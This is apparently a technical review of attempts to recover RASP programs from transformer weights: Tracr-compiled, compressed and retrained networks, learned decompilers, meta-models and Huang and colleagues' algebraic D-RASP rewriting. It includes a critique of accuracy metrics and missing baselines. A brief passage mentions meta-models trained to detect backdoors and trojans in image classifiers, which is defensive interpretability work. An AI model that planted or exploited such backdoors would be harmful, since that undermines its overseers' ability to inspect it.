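Thurnherr and Riesen give one example of a program that differs from the original but is equivalent to it. One version applies abs(x) to a variable, while the other keeps positive values and replaces everything else with zero. These functions differ for negative numbers, but the variable comes from a SelectorWidth, which counts matches and so never returns a negative number. Both functions therefore leave the variable unchanged, and the two versions should compile to the same weights. A decompiler can only guess between them, and exact match would count half of its guesses as failures.

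### A gap that greedy decoding can't produce

The fall in exact match from 30% to 26% needs a different explanation, because a program with one wrong token has already failed, whether or not more mistakes follow. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the two modes must have the same exact-match rate. If the decompiler gets every token right when given the correct earlier tokens, its own output matches those tokens at every step, so it also gets every token right by itself. The converse holds for the same reason.

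The two modes must therefore have differed in some other way. Thurnherr and Riesen don't say how they chose each token, but random sampling could have caused the gap. If the decompiler gives the correct function a probability of 51% and an interchangeable one 49%, greedy decoding always picks the correct one, whereas sampling picks it only about half the time. Different test programs are a less likely cause, since two sets of 1,000 would differ this much by chance only a few percent of the time. If sampling was the cause, greedy decoding would probably also have raised the 73% a little.

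### What more data did

Thurnherr began with a simplified dataset that left out Map and SequenceMap and allowed Select to test only for equality. A small MLP trained on 10,000 of these programs reached about 15% exact match. A transformer did better, but only changes to the data reliably improved its results further, despite more than a month spent changing its architecture and the encoding.

| Dataset | Programs | Exact match |
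|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 30,000 | 25% |
| Simplified | 120,000 | 34% |
| Simplified, after removing faulty compilations | Not stated | 40% |
| Full | 50,000 | About 15% |
| Full | About 550,000 | 30.6% |

Exact match rose by about 4.5 percentage points per doubling of the data on both datasets. If that continued, reaching 50% would take about 11 million programs, which Baker's script could compile in two or three days. But each estimate rests on only two measurements, and exact match can't rise to 100% while some programs compile to identical weights.

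Removing the faulty compilations raised the score by six points, a larger gain than doubling the data would have given. But if the filter also removed faulty pairs from the test programs, part of the gain may come from an easier test, because the decompiler had little chance of getting those pairs right.

The full dataset added two operations and a long list of functions, but this hindered the decompiler less than Thurnherr had expected. The decompiler generally recognized common operations more reliably than rare ones. Frequency didn't explain all the differences, though, so some operations are probably harder to recognize than others.

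### Baker's 73% of tokens

Baker's best decompiler for unmodified compiled models, with 774 million parameters, predicted 73.04% of tokens correctly but reproduced only 0.4% of programs exactly (0.3% in another passage of the thesis). Even on its training programs, it reproduced only about 10% exactly. That figure was still rising after the scores on new programs had leveled off, a sign of overfitting. Adding noise to the weights and randomly dropping more of the inputs during training reduced the overfitting but barely changed the accuracy.

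In a separate test, Baker trained a network to compress and reconstruct programs, which it did with 94% accuracy. The decompiler's main difficulty was therefore probably extracting programs from the weights rather than writing them in the required format.

The 73% also includes tokens that are easy to predict. If the five operations are equally common, empty places and the names of result variables make up 36% of the tokens in this format. A decompiler that got all of those right could reach 73% overall with only 58% accuracy on the remaining tokens, which specify the operations, functions and inputs.

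Map operations caused the most trouble. In one typical prediction, the decompiler missed three of them. Baker blames the way Tracr merges operations into a single MLP, which can happen in two situations:

- One Map feeds directly into another. If Tracr fuses them, the weights no longer show that there were two steps. A decompiler that writes one Map is then right about the network, but it loses marks.

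- Two operations run side by side. Tracr puts their hidden units into the same MLP, but each group of units still has its own inputs and outputs in the residual stream. The information is still there, so the decompiler could in principle learn to separate them.

Baker applies the second explanation to a Map beside an Aggregate, reasoning that an Aggregate needs an MLP. That fits poorly with the compiled examples in which the attention head does all the averaging and the MLP is unused. The explanation would be more convincing for a SelectorWidth, which does use an MLP.

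The decompiler also confused functions within Maps, and some of these errors were probably unavoidable too. For whole numbers, "less than 3" and "less than or equal to 2" give the same table of true and false values. Baker's format records the comparison but apparently not the constant, so two programs with different tokens can have the same weights.

### From token accuracy to exact match

If a decompiler gets each token right with probability a, independently of the others, it reproduces a program of n tokens with probability

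```
exact match = aⁿ
```

Recovery accuracy falls quickly as programs get longer. In Baker's format, a five-line program has 25 tokens and a ten-line program has 50.

| Token accuracy | Exact match, 25 tokens | Exact match, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.04% | 0.00002% |
| 90% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 96% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 78% | 61% |

At first sight, the formula explains why 73% token accuracy goes with almost no perfect programs. But it predicts far fewer than Baker found. Even if all the programs had only five lines, 0.4% would be about ten times the predicted rate, and Baker's programs are usually longer than that. The other scores in the thesis are just as hard to reconcile with independent errors. The last column below shows what they would produce in ten-line programs:

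| Programs with token accuracy | Baker's result | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 95.4% | 99.96% |
| Above 70% | 58.4% | 63% |
| Above 80% | 32.6% | 10% |
| Above 90% | 13.3% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

The real results are much more spread out, with many more very good and very bad programs. Differences between easy and hard tokens within a program can't explain this. If 20 of 50 tokens were certain and the other 30 had a 55% chance each, the average would still be 73%, but the chance of a perfect program would be about a tenth of what it would be if every token had a 73% chance. The errors must therefore cluster in certain programs.

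Baker's descriptions of 12 predictions show how that happens. The only errors in the five with at least 90% token accuracy were wrong functions, wrong variables or inputs in the wrong order. All six with 60% or less had missed an operation or added one. One of these scored 60% although the only mistake listed was a missed Map, presumably because the omission moved all the later lines up.

The formula fits Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler better. When given the correct earlier tokens, it predicted at least 90% of tokens correctly for about 85% of programs, and at least 68% for every program. They give no average, but these figures and the 30% of programs recovered perfectly put it between about 90% and 97%. An eight-line program in their format has 32 tokens, so a token accuracy of 96.4% would give an exact-match rate of 31%. Supplying the correct earlier tokens keeps one mistake from causing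 others.

### A third project without published comparisons

Baker was part of a group around Lauro Langosco at Cambridge that also trained decompilers. In 2024, Thurnherr and Riesen listed the group's paper, *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability*, as a manuscript in preparation. According to Atkinson, the group used meta-models to detect trojans (hidden malicious behaviors) in image models and to generate RASP code from Tracr's compiled transformers. In *Meta-Models* (2024), Costarelli, Allen and colleagues credit the group with the meta-model approach, although their own meta-model uses a language model's activations to answer yes-or-no questions about that model's behavior. None of these accounts includes a score for the decompiler.

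In a separate paper, *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained a meta-model on the weights of about 4,000 image classifiers to detect which ones had a backdoor, which lets an attacker trigger a chosen wrong answer with a special input. Success at this task is little evidence of how well the group's decompiler worked, because a decompiler has to get dozens of connected tokens right rather than a single yes-or-no answer.

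### Why the two scores of 73% aren't comparable

The best-known figure from each of the other two projects is 73%, but Baker's is the share of tokens predicted correctly, while Thurnherr and Riesen's is the share of programs that give the right outputs.

| | Baker | Thurnherr and Riesen |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | Up to 15 lines | 5 to 12 lines |
| Tokens per line | 5 | 4 |
| Method of writing | All lines at once | One token at a time |
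| Programs used for scoring | A held-out set that also guided the choice of model | 1,000 generated separately |
| Token accuracy | 73% | About 90% to 97%, with correct tokens supplied |
| Exact match | 0.4% | 26% or 30% |
| Functional equivalence | Not reported | 73% |

Even the token accuracies measure different abilities. A decompiler that predicts all the lines at once and misses a Map on the first of four lines may get only 3 of 20 tokens right. One that receives the correct earlier tokens might get only the Map token wrong, because it is then given the correct token and can get the other 15 of 16 tokens right.

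Exact match is a fairer comparison, since supplying the correct earlier tokens doesn't change it under greedy decoding. The difference in program length helps Thurnherr and Riesen, but it is too small to explain the gap. At 96.4% per token, their decompiler would reproduce about 16% of 50-token programs, 40 times Baker's rate. Writing one token at a time probably also helped. But the projects used different functions, input types and ways of encoding the weights, and nobody has trained both decompilers on the same data to find out which differences mattered.

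Baker couldn't easily have measured functional equivalence, because programs can't run without their constants. The 0.4% figure may therefore leave out many functionally equivalent programs. In the other project, the share of functionally equivalent programs was almost three times the share of exact matches.

### How much the 73% proves

With 1,000 test programs, chance could move the 73% by about three points either way. What the test programs contain matters more.

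The random programs that return `None` at every position are easy to match, because a decompiler can get most of the lines wrong and still produce a program that does the same. Suppose a share c of the test programs are like this and the decompiler gets all of them right. Its success rate on the rest is then

```
(0.73 − c) / (1 − c)
```

If c is 20%, the rate on the remaining programs is 66%, and if c is 40%, it is 55%. Thurnherr suspected that such programs accounted for the extra equivalent programs in the mode with supplied tokens, but on inspection found that the decompiler had also recovered more complex functions. A separate score for programs whose output depends on the input is still needed. The score of a decompiler that ignores the weights and always writes the same `None` program would also be a useful baseline.

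Exact duplicates matter less. They made up 5% of the sample. If the same share of test programs had also been in the training data and the decompiler had memorized all of them, it would still have scored almost 72% on the rest.

The compiled networks also accept only a small range of inputs, which makes it easier for different programs to produce the same outputs. This doesn't matter when describing a particular network, since it can't receive any other inputs. But on longer lists or larger numbers, the recovered program might give different results from the original, even though both describe the network equally well.

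A recovered program could also match the network's outputs but compute them by a different method. For interpretability, that would be a failure, although it counts as a success in the 73%. Comparing compiled weights would catch many such cases, but Thurnherr and Riesen report only the comparison of outputs.

A user could usually identify the remaining 27% by running the recovered program and the network on the same inputs. If the outputs differed, the user could discard the program and have the decompiler sample another. Neither project tested this, but if every network had the same 73% chance on each attempt, three attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because some networks are harder to decompile and would fail repeatedly.

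The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, so the 73% doesn't measure how well the decompiler would do on code that people write. Thurnherr and Riesen report no test on such code. Thurnherr also helped create TracrBench, but some of its programs are an unsuitable length for this test, and some use functions, such as factorial, that may not be in the decompiler's fixed list. A few dozen suitable programs would still be enough to reveal a large drop in performance.

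These results are all for weights compiled by Tracr, which are the easiest kind to decompile. The network that scored 73% learned much of Tracr's inverse from examples, but a hand-written inverse should score close to 100% on the same weights.

### A decompiler a thousand times larger than its subject

Thurnherr and Riesen's best decompiler has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. At the same ratio, a decompiler for Llama-3-8B would need 8 trillion parameters. Atkinson observed in 2024 that every paper on using one model to interpret another's weights had applied a medium-sized model to a small or tiny one. That was still true in 2026, when *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt) trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of small transformers.

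| Project | Parameters of the reading model | Parameters of the network it reads | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurnherr and Riesen, compiled transformers | About 30 million | Tens of thousands | 1,000 |
| Atkinson, image classifiers | 400 million | 1.2 million | 330 |
| Atkinson, string recognizers | 3 million | 5,000 | 600 |
| Kabra and colleagues, small transformers | 3 billion | About 2,000 | 1.5 million |

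These ratios don't show how large a reading model has to be. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler worked best with the smallest width and the fewest layers they tried, so an even smaller one might have done as well. Kabra and colleagues used an existing language model that could already handle questions in English, and most of its parameters have nothing to do with weights. A decompiler has to learn Tracr's rules only once, however large the network is, so its size need not grow in proportion to the network's. Nobody has measured how the required decompiler size grows with network size.

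Longer inputs and outputs would be a problem even if the ratio fell. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding all of a network's weights into a language model would take too much compute beyond a few million parameters. A larger network would also usually need a longer program, which leaves more room for error. If errors were independent, a decompiler with 99% accuracy per token would get a 32-token program fully correct 72% of the time, but a 1,000-token program only about once in 23,000 attempts.

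Thurnherr and Riesen suggest making the task smaller. A decompiler could analyze one part of a network at a time, or look for particular features, such as backdoors, instead of writing out the whole program. Atkinson is not convinced that the first option will necessarily work, because dividing a large model into parts might lose important aspects of what it does. The second would make the output much shorter but find only the features someone had thought to look for.

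### Code that still needs interpreting

Even after a perfect decompilation, a person still has to work out what the program does. Thurnherr and Riesen say it would be wrong to call the recovered programs human-readable, since it can take minutes to understand 5 to 12 lines. Thurnherr compares going from weights to RASP with going from machine code to assembly language, which shows each instruction but not the program's purpose.

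The abs(x) example shows one reason. A reader who sees abs(x) would naturally assume that x can be negative. To find out that the step does nothing, they have to trace x back to a SelectorWidth and remember that counts are never negative. Software could remove many such steps by computing which values each variable can take, which Tracr already does when it compiles a program.

Some of the difficulty comes from the random programs, which have no purpose for a reader to discover. The two-line histogram program is also written in RASP, and someone who knows the language can understand it almost at once. A decompiler's output might be quite readable for a program like that, but for a long program the reader would still have to work out how the lines combine into an algorithm.

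## Decompiling compressed and retrained transformers

To find out whether a learned decompiler can cope with weights that no longer follow Tracr's rules, Baker took three steps towards ordinary networks and trained a separate decompiler for each:

1. Compiled networks have exactly the weights that Tracr computed.
2. Compressed networks keep the compiled attention heads and MLPs but have a smaller residual stream, which they read and write through a learned matrix.
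3. Retrained networks, which the thesis calls "natural", start from random weights and learn all of them by copying a compiled network layer by layer.

The last two use distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher here is always the compiled network.

### Compressing the residual stream

The compression method comes from Lindner and colleagues. Tracr gives every variable its own space in the residual stream, D dimensions in all, and the method squeezes these into a smaller number d. A single matrix W does the work everywhere in the network. Before each layer, W expands the d stored numbers into the D values that the compiled layer expects. After the layer, the transpose Wᵀ squeezes the result back into d numbers. (This is Baker's notation. Lindner and colleagues call the reading matrix Wᵀ and the writing matrix W.)

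The compiled weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts only W, using two losses with equal weight:

```
L_out   = difference between the final outputs of teacher and student
L_layer = Σ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²,  summed over the layers i
```

Here `hᵢ` is the output of the teacher's layer i, and `ĥᵢ` is the output of the student's layer i before Wᵀ compresses it. The second loss is meant to make the student reach its answer by the same steps as the teacher.

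A small example shows how two variables can share a dimension. Suppose a network has three variables, `is_x`, `indices=0` and `indices=1`, but only two dimensions to store them in. This matrix would do:

```
W = | 1   0   0 |
    | 0   1  −1 |
```

| Case | Values written | Stored | Values read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| An x at position 0 | [1, 1, 0] | [1, 1] | [1, 1, −1] |
| Another letter at position 1 | [0, 0, 1] | [0, −1] | [0, −1, 1] |
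| Both positions at once | [0, 1, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 0, 0] |

The two position variables share one dimension with opposite signs, which is a small example of superposition. When one is active, reading the other gives −1 instead of 0, but an MLP that detects positive values can remove this error with its ReLU. If both were active, they would cancel and both values would be lost, but this never happens because a token has only one position.

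### Folding the matrix into the weights

Baker wanted the decompiler to read compressed networks in the same format as compiled ones, without a separate W. Since W acts directly before and after matrices that the network already has, it can be multiplied into them:

```
reading:  (r · W) · W_Q  = r · (W · W_Q)
writing:  (y · W_O) · Wᵀ = y · (W_O · Wᵀ)
```

`r` is the compressed residual stream, and `W_O` is the matrix an attention layer uses to write its result. The other attention matrices that read from the stream change the same way as `W_Q`. In an MLP, W is folded into the first matrix, and Wᵀ is folded into the second matrix and its bias. (One line of the thesis's algorithm mistakenly multiplies the first bias by W as well.) Baker confirmed in code that the folded and unfolded networks give the same outputs.

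In the example, a hidden unit that reads only `indices=1` has input weights [0, 0, 1]. After folding, the weights are [0, −1], so the unit reads the shared dimension with a negative sign. These two weights alone don't show that the unit detects position 1, so a decompiler has to infer this from how the other layers use the shared dimension.

Some of the original structure is still visible after folding. Compression keeps the number of layers and heads, and as *InterpBench* points out, components that were entirely zero remain in the compressed model. An unused MLP is therefore still easy to recognize.

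### What Lindner and colleagues found about superposition

Lindner and colleagues compressed the compiled transformer that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. They could shrink its residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting performance, but errors grew below 6. They examined WᵀW for the eight-dimensional version, which shows what survives when one layer writes a value and a later layer reads it.

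The variables that matter for the answer mostly kept separate dimensions. The network dropped the inputs for the letters a, b and c, which the program never needs to tell apart. The position variables overlapped, as in the example above. `is_x` and the input dimension for the letter x also overlapped, but for a different reason. They carry nearly the same information, so mixing them up does little harm. Earlier work on superposition had looked mainly at independent features, whereas variables in a program often depend on each other.

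On a sorting program, the compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled network (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The difference came from the variable that holds each item's target position. The compiled network stores it as a one-hot vector, while the compressed one seemed to use a single number. Training W alone changed how the network represents a variable, so the compiler's labels were no longer an exact ground truth.

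*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) later compressed Tracr models for reversing and sorting, with an extra ReLU in the compression step. It estimated each model's number of "effective features", a count that weights each feature by its share of the network's activity. The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features. Compressing it towards 12 dimensions removed unused space, but compressing it further made performance decline and then collapse. The network never represented more features than it had dimensions, probably because these tasks keep most features active, while superposition needs features that are usually inactive.

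Baker halved the residual stream. Halving it for the reversal program would leave about 22 of its 45 dimensions, still nearly twice its 12 effective features. If the random programs resemble reversal, many of Baker's compressed networks would have dense weights but little superposition.

### Training 221,000 students

Lindner and colleagues hadn't released their compression code, so Baker wrote a new version. At first it used only the layer loss, on the assumption that a student that copies every step will also get the right answer. The students agreed with their teachers only about 70% of the time on average, and many scored 0%. Other ways of measuring the layer differences gave about the same results.

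The layer loss checks what each layer computes, but not whether the final answer survives in the compressed stream. No later layer reads the answer, so the layer loss didn't penalize W for discarding the dimensions that hold it. Adding the output loss fixed this and raised average agreement to about 98%.

A second problem was that one-hot inputs activate only a small part of the network at a time, which leaves most of W with no gradient. Baker tested this without compression, so that the ideal W was the identity matrix. Training on real inputs left noise in W, and training on random vectors removed it. In the final recipe, every step combined the layer loss on random vectors with the output loss on real inputs. Average agreement was lower, at 87%, but more than 60% of the students matched their teachers perfectly, and Baker could discard the poor ones early.

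A student entered the dataset only if it agreed with its teacher more than 90% of the time and had a loss below 0.05. The second condition was meant to exclude students that had only learned a program's constant output.

Baker made 150,000 compressed networks, which took 20,000 CPU hours according to one passage of the thesis and 25,000 according to another. Baker also saved three more versions of each network from extra rounds of training, bringing the total to 600,000, but the extra versions were too similar to help.

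Baker used the same recipe for the retrained networks but froze nothing. He made 71,000 of them in about 5,000 CPU hours, or a little over four minutes each. The thesis gives ten minutes each, which would have taken nearly 12,000 hours. SIIT usually takes hours per network, far longer than either figure.

### Lower scores and much less data

| | Compiled | Compressed | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
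| Networks in the dataset | About 900,000 | 150,000, plus near-copies | 71,000 |
| Parameters of the decompiler | 774 million | 377 million | 377 million |
| Token accuracy | 73.04% | 66.38% | 60.18% |
| Exact match | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Programs with over 90% of tokens correct | 13.3% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| Programs with over 70% of tokens correct | 58.4% | 38% | 8.4% |
| Programs with over 50% of tokens correct | 95.4% | 87% | 88.9% |

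Token accuracy falls by only 13 points from the first column to the last, but the share of programs the decompiler gets mostly right drops to nearly zero.

Overfitting was severe from the second step on. With 377 million parameters, the decompiler for compressed networks got worse on new programs from the start of training. Baker cut it to 125 million, then 42 million, then 10 million parameters, and only the smallest overfitted noticeably less. Baker then returned to the larger model, added noise to the weights and randomly dropped some of the inputs. Noise of 0.4 standard deviations with 30% of inputs dropped was enough only when Baker also reduced the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value. The decompiler for retrained networks used the same settings and still overfitted. Noise that stops a decompiler from memorizing a network may also obscure the details it needs to read.

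Baker's explanation is that training leaves slightly different noise in every network, which a decompiler can use to recognize individual training examples. In compiled networks, the same operation often produces the same block of weights. Baker thought about a million compressed networks might be enough, but couldn't afford them. Baker did not test two cheaper ideas: starting from the decompiler already trained on compiled weights, and adding shuffled copies of each network.

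It is therefore impossible to tell from the table how much harder the weights became to decompile, because the amount of data also fell. Baker had also seen overfitting on compiled weights with only 300,000 programs. A decompiler trained on 71,000 compiled networks would have been the right comparison for the last column, but the thesis doesn't include one.

With little extra work, Baker could also have tested how well a decompiler works on dense weights when it has plenty of data, by applying random rotations to the residual streams of all 900,000 compiled networks. Lindner and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream can disguise a compiled network. A random rotation folds into the weights just as W does, but it loses no information, so the network computes exactly what it did before and needs no training.

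### Is 60% impressive?

Baker called the 60% score on retrained networks "an impressive result", given that the networks were trained from scratch with very few constraints. Whether 60% is impressive depends on what a decompiler could score without using the weights.

Baker's format has five tokens per line. Suppose the five operations are equally common, the result variables are numbered in order, and a guesser knows how many lines the program has. It writes the same thing on every line apart from the line's number:

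| Token | Guess | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Select | 20% |
| First argument | Anything | 0% at worst |
| Second argument | Empty | 20% (SelectorWidth) |
| Third argument | Empty | 60% (SelectorWidth, Map and Aggregate) |
| Result variable | The next number | 100% |

A guesser that never writes a valid line averages 40%. One that had learned the common patterns would do better. For example, the first line can't be an Aggregate or a SelectorWidth, and its variables can only be `tokens` and `indices`. Such a guesser could plausibly reach 50%, though only a test on Baker's dataset could determine the actual figure. If it reached 50%, the decompiler for retrained networks would have closed only about a fifth of the gap between guessing and a perfect score.

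How the scores are spread is another reason for doubt. If every token in a ten-line program had the same 60.18% chance of being right, independently of the others, the results would look much like the real ones:

| Programs with token accuracy | Baker's result, retrained | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 88.9% | 91% |
| Above 60% | 43% | 46% |
| Above 70% | 8.4% | 6% |
| Above 80% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

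Scores varied far more on compiled networks than on retrained ones, and many programs were almost entirely right, which guessing can't achieve. The same is true to a lesser degree of compressed networks, where 5.5% of programs scored above 90%. On retrained networks, nearly all programs scored about equally well, as expected if most of the correct tokens came from the format and common patterns. A decompiler that recovered a little information from every network would produce a similar spread, so the even scores don't prove that the decompiler was guessing.

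A control with the wrong weights would help show whether the decompiler's accuracy comes from reading the network's computation. One would give the decompiler a different network's weights, or the right network's weights in scrambled order, and score its answer against the original program. Any accuracy that remained couldn't have come from reading the right network's computation. The thesis reports neither this control nor a guesser's score.

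Scores from other attempts to read weights can mislead without such checks. Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to work out an MLP block's output from its weights, but its accuracy stuck at 45%. They then found that a classifier given only the block's input, without its weights, scored 45.1%. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 which language each of three small text models had been trained on. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, which was correct for only one of the three models. Atkinson printed the chance score beside some of the results. In one, at least one of two classes appeared among ten guesses 56% of the time, well above the 2% expected by chance.

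A network's shape can also reveal part of the answer. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) told its model not to identify a dataset from the image size and the number of outputs alone. Baker's retrained networks have the same architecture as the compressed ones, so the number of layers still reflects how many steps the program has. A fair control would keep each network's shape and replace its weights with random numbers.

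### Retrained, but still following the compiler's plan

Baker also took the 60% as a sign that transformers have basic components that emerge repeatedly from random starting points. The training method undermines this conclusion. The components recur because the layer loss requires each layer of the student to produce the same values as the same layer of the compiled teacher. If the teacher's second layer counts matching letters, the student's second layer has to learn to count them too.

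Training leaves open how each layer of the student computes its results, for example which hidden neurons it uses, and how the residual stream stores them. This makes the weights harder to read than compiled ones. Ordinary training leaves more open because it optimizes only the final output, so a network may learn a different algorithm altogether, as the one-layer sorting networks of Weiss and colleagues did. Baker acknowledges elsewhere in the thesis that the retrained networks are more constrained than conventional ones.

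The constraint also makes the experiment possible. Training a decompiler requires the correct program for every network in the training set, and nobody knows the correct program for a network trained only on its outputs. Atkinson describes a dilemma in which researchers have to force a property into a network to be sure it is there, but wouldn't need a trained reader if they could already tell which properties a network had.

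### Later readers answer in words

No one appears to have published a learned decompiler that goes beyond Baker's third step. Thurnherr and Riesen returned to compiled weights a year later. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability*, a LessWrong forum post, observes that turning weights into source code has worked only because the training examples were compiled from source code, and suggests trying to generalize beyond compiled examples.

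Most models trained to read conventionally trained weights do something easier than writing a program. Kabra and colleagues' model gives short answers to fixed questions, such as whether a network has dead neurons. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train language models to describe in plain language how fine-tuning has changed them. The model in *LoRAcles* reads LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a language model during fine-tuning, and answers questions about what the fine-tuned model learned.

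These projects avoid the missing-program problem because their creators control what the models are trained on. Someone who fine-tunes a model on certain documents knows what it should have learned from them, even without knowing how it stores or uses the information. The projects' answers are sentences about what a model has learned, which are less exact than a recovered program. They are also much harder to check, since a user can run a recovered program and compare its outputs with the network's.

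In February 2026, Huang and colleagues still described recovering a compact program from a trained transformer as an open problem. Their solution does not use a learned decompiler.

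## Rewriting trained transformers as programs without a learned decompiler

A researcher can also derive a program from a network's weights by algebra, without a training set of programs. This is easiest when the network's designers plan for it, as Friedman and colleagues did in 2023.

### Networks built to become code

Friedman and colleagues restrict what each component of the network can do. An attention head selects one variable as its query, one as its key and one to copy, and it learns a table that matches each query value to one key value. Other heads count matches instead of copying, and each MLP is a lookup table with two inputs. After training, each of these choices becomes a few lines of Python.

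Gradient descent can't adjust all-or-nothing choices, so during training each choice is a set of probabilities over the options. Training gradually lowers a temperature setting, which pushes these probabilities towards 0 and 1.

Friedman and colleagues tried this on the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues used to introduce RASP, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. On five of them, the best network got more than 99% of the output tokens right. The weakest result was 76%, for listing letters in order of frequency. In the hardest setting, with longer inputs and a larger vocabulary, accuracy was more than 50 points below that of ordinary transformers. Friedman and colleagues attribute the errors mostly to training, because they could write perfect programs by hand for many of these tasks under the same restrictions.

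The resulting code can still be hard to follow. One sorting program has about 300 lines and relies on many rules of thumb. For example, one head looks for a 1 when the network fills the first positions and for a 4 when it fills later ones. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) examined frequency-ranking programs of more than 2,000 lines in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*. They could trace individual errors but could not recover the whole algorithm. They also found that replacing a network's mixtures of choices with single choices can ruin its accuracy. One addition network got 90.5% of complete answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right.

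### Multiplying out an ordinary transformer

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Huang and colleagues presented a method for rewriting a normally trained GPT-2-style transformer in Decompiled RASP (D-RASP), a dialect of RASP with similar operations. The main difference is that a D-RASP selector holds scores instead of true and false values, and Aggregate passes these scores through a softmax, as an attention head does.

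The rewriting relies on the fact that the residual stream starts out as a sum. If `t` is the one-hot vector for a token and `p` the one for its position, the network begins with `E·t + P·p`, where `E` and `P` are its two embedding matrices. The score that a head gives to another position, with token `t′` and position `p′`, then multiplies out into four terms:

```
(E·t + P·p)ᵀ · W_QK · (E·t′ + P·p′)
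   = tᵀ·(Eᵀ·W_QK·E)·t′  +  tᵀ·(Eᵀ·W_QK·P)·p′
   + pᵀ·(Pᵀ·W_QK·E)·t′  +  pᵀ·(Pᵀ·W_QK·P)·p′
```

Each term becomes one Select in the program. The matrix in the first term has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry shows how strongly one token attends to another. The program no longer uses the dimensions of the residual stream, which usually mean nothing individually. The same method works in later layers, where every route that information can take through the attention heads gets its own variable. An MLP becomes an item-by-item function, which is still a black box.

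Layer normalization, which Tracr's networks lack, divides each vector by its own standard deviation. This varies with the input, so the sum no longer multiplies out neatly. Huang and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a constant, which they train to change the network's outputs as little as possible. They prove that the rewriting is exact if this replacement doesn't change the outputs at all. If it changes too many outputs, the method fails.

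The resulting program is faithful but can be very long, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. A network with one layer of four heads becomes 56 lines of D-RASP, while one with four layers of four heads each becomes 16,201,616 lines.

### From 56 lines to three

The 56-line program comes from a network that finds the most frequent letter in a string. For "hello", it reads a start marker, the five letters and a separator, and should then output "l". Huang and colleagues illustrate the pruning on the 13-line program for a network with a single head:

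| Lines | What they compute | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Four Selects | The attention scores, one line for each of the four terms | Gone, so the head attends equally to everything |
| One Aggregate | The average of the tokens the head attends to | Kept |
| One Aggregate | The average of their positions | Gone |
| One item-by-item function | The MLP | Gone |
| Five projections | What the token, the position, the two averages and the MLP each add to the answer | Only the one for the average of the tokens is left |
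| One softmax | The final prediction | Kept |

To find out which parts matter, the procedure puts a gate on every connection. Closing a gate replaces the value passing through it with a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. The procedure trains all the gates together, penalizing both departures from the original network's outputs and each gate left open. Because 16 million lines are too many to write out and prune individually, it first removes connections between whole components, then routes through the remaining connections, and finally single Selects.

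The last step simplifies what is left. Where possible, the method replaces each remaining matrix or MLP with an entry from a small library, such as the identity matrix or a function that keeps only the largest value. The finished program, in slightly simplified notation, is:

```
a1         = aggregate(all positions equally, token)
scores     = project(a1, identity matrix)
prediction = softmax(scores)
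```

At the separator, the first line averages seven tokens. In `a1`, "l" has a share of 2/7, and "h", "e" and "o" have 1/7 each. As Huang and colleagues explain, the second line passes these shares directly to the output, and the network outputs the letter with the largest share. The second line ignores the start marker and the separator. The compiled histogram program had to use BOS to turn shares back into counts, but this network only has to compare the shares.

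The four-layer network's 16 million lines shrink to an equivalent three-line program. Huang and colleagues also trained ten copies of the one-layer network from different random starting points. Pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten networks gave the same program. The program therefore seems to describe the algorithm regardless of which head performs it.

The recovered sorting program repeatedly finds the next larger number, whereas the usual RASP program counts smaller items. The trained network writes its answer one number at a time, and its attention favors the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. An MLP then picks the strongest candidate, or ends the list if there is none.

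Most of the programs need more interpretation than the three-line one. The library supplied only 34% of the Selects, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP functions in the published programs. The method makes the other matrices as sparse as it can and rounds them to whole numbers if the program still works. A person then has to read these matrices as heat maps and work out the remaining MLPs from sample inputs and outputs.

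### Which networks have a short program

The networks had one, two or four layers, up to four heads per layer, and a residual stream of 16, 64 or 256 dimensions. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. A network counted as generalizing if it got at least 90% of the longest inputs entirely right. Decompilation counted as successful if a pruned program matched all the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

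Eleven tasks were algorithms such as sorting, copying and adding. The other 17 were formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For these, the network had to predict which symbols could come next.

| Tasks | Best network generalizes to longer inputs | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 8 algorithms | Yes | 8 |
| 3 algorithms | No | 0 |
| 14 formal languages | Yes | 9 |
| 3 formal languages | No | 0 |

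Earlier theory predicted a link of this kind for C-RASP, a dialect whose programs count how often a condition has held so far in the input. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved, for an idealized form of training, that transformers generalize to longer inputs on any function that a C-RASP program can express. It is only conjectured that they generalize on no other functions. Neither the theorem nor the conjecture establishes that a trained network runs a short program, but the recovered programs are evidence that many do.

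The comparison could be unfair, because a network that fails on long inputs gives erratic answers there, which no short program could reproduce. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but poor on longer inputs, and decompiled them on the short inputs only. Three now yielded a program. For the other three, the match was still close to zero once the layer normalization was constant, so erratic answers were only part of the problem.

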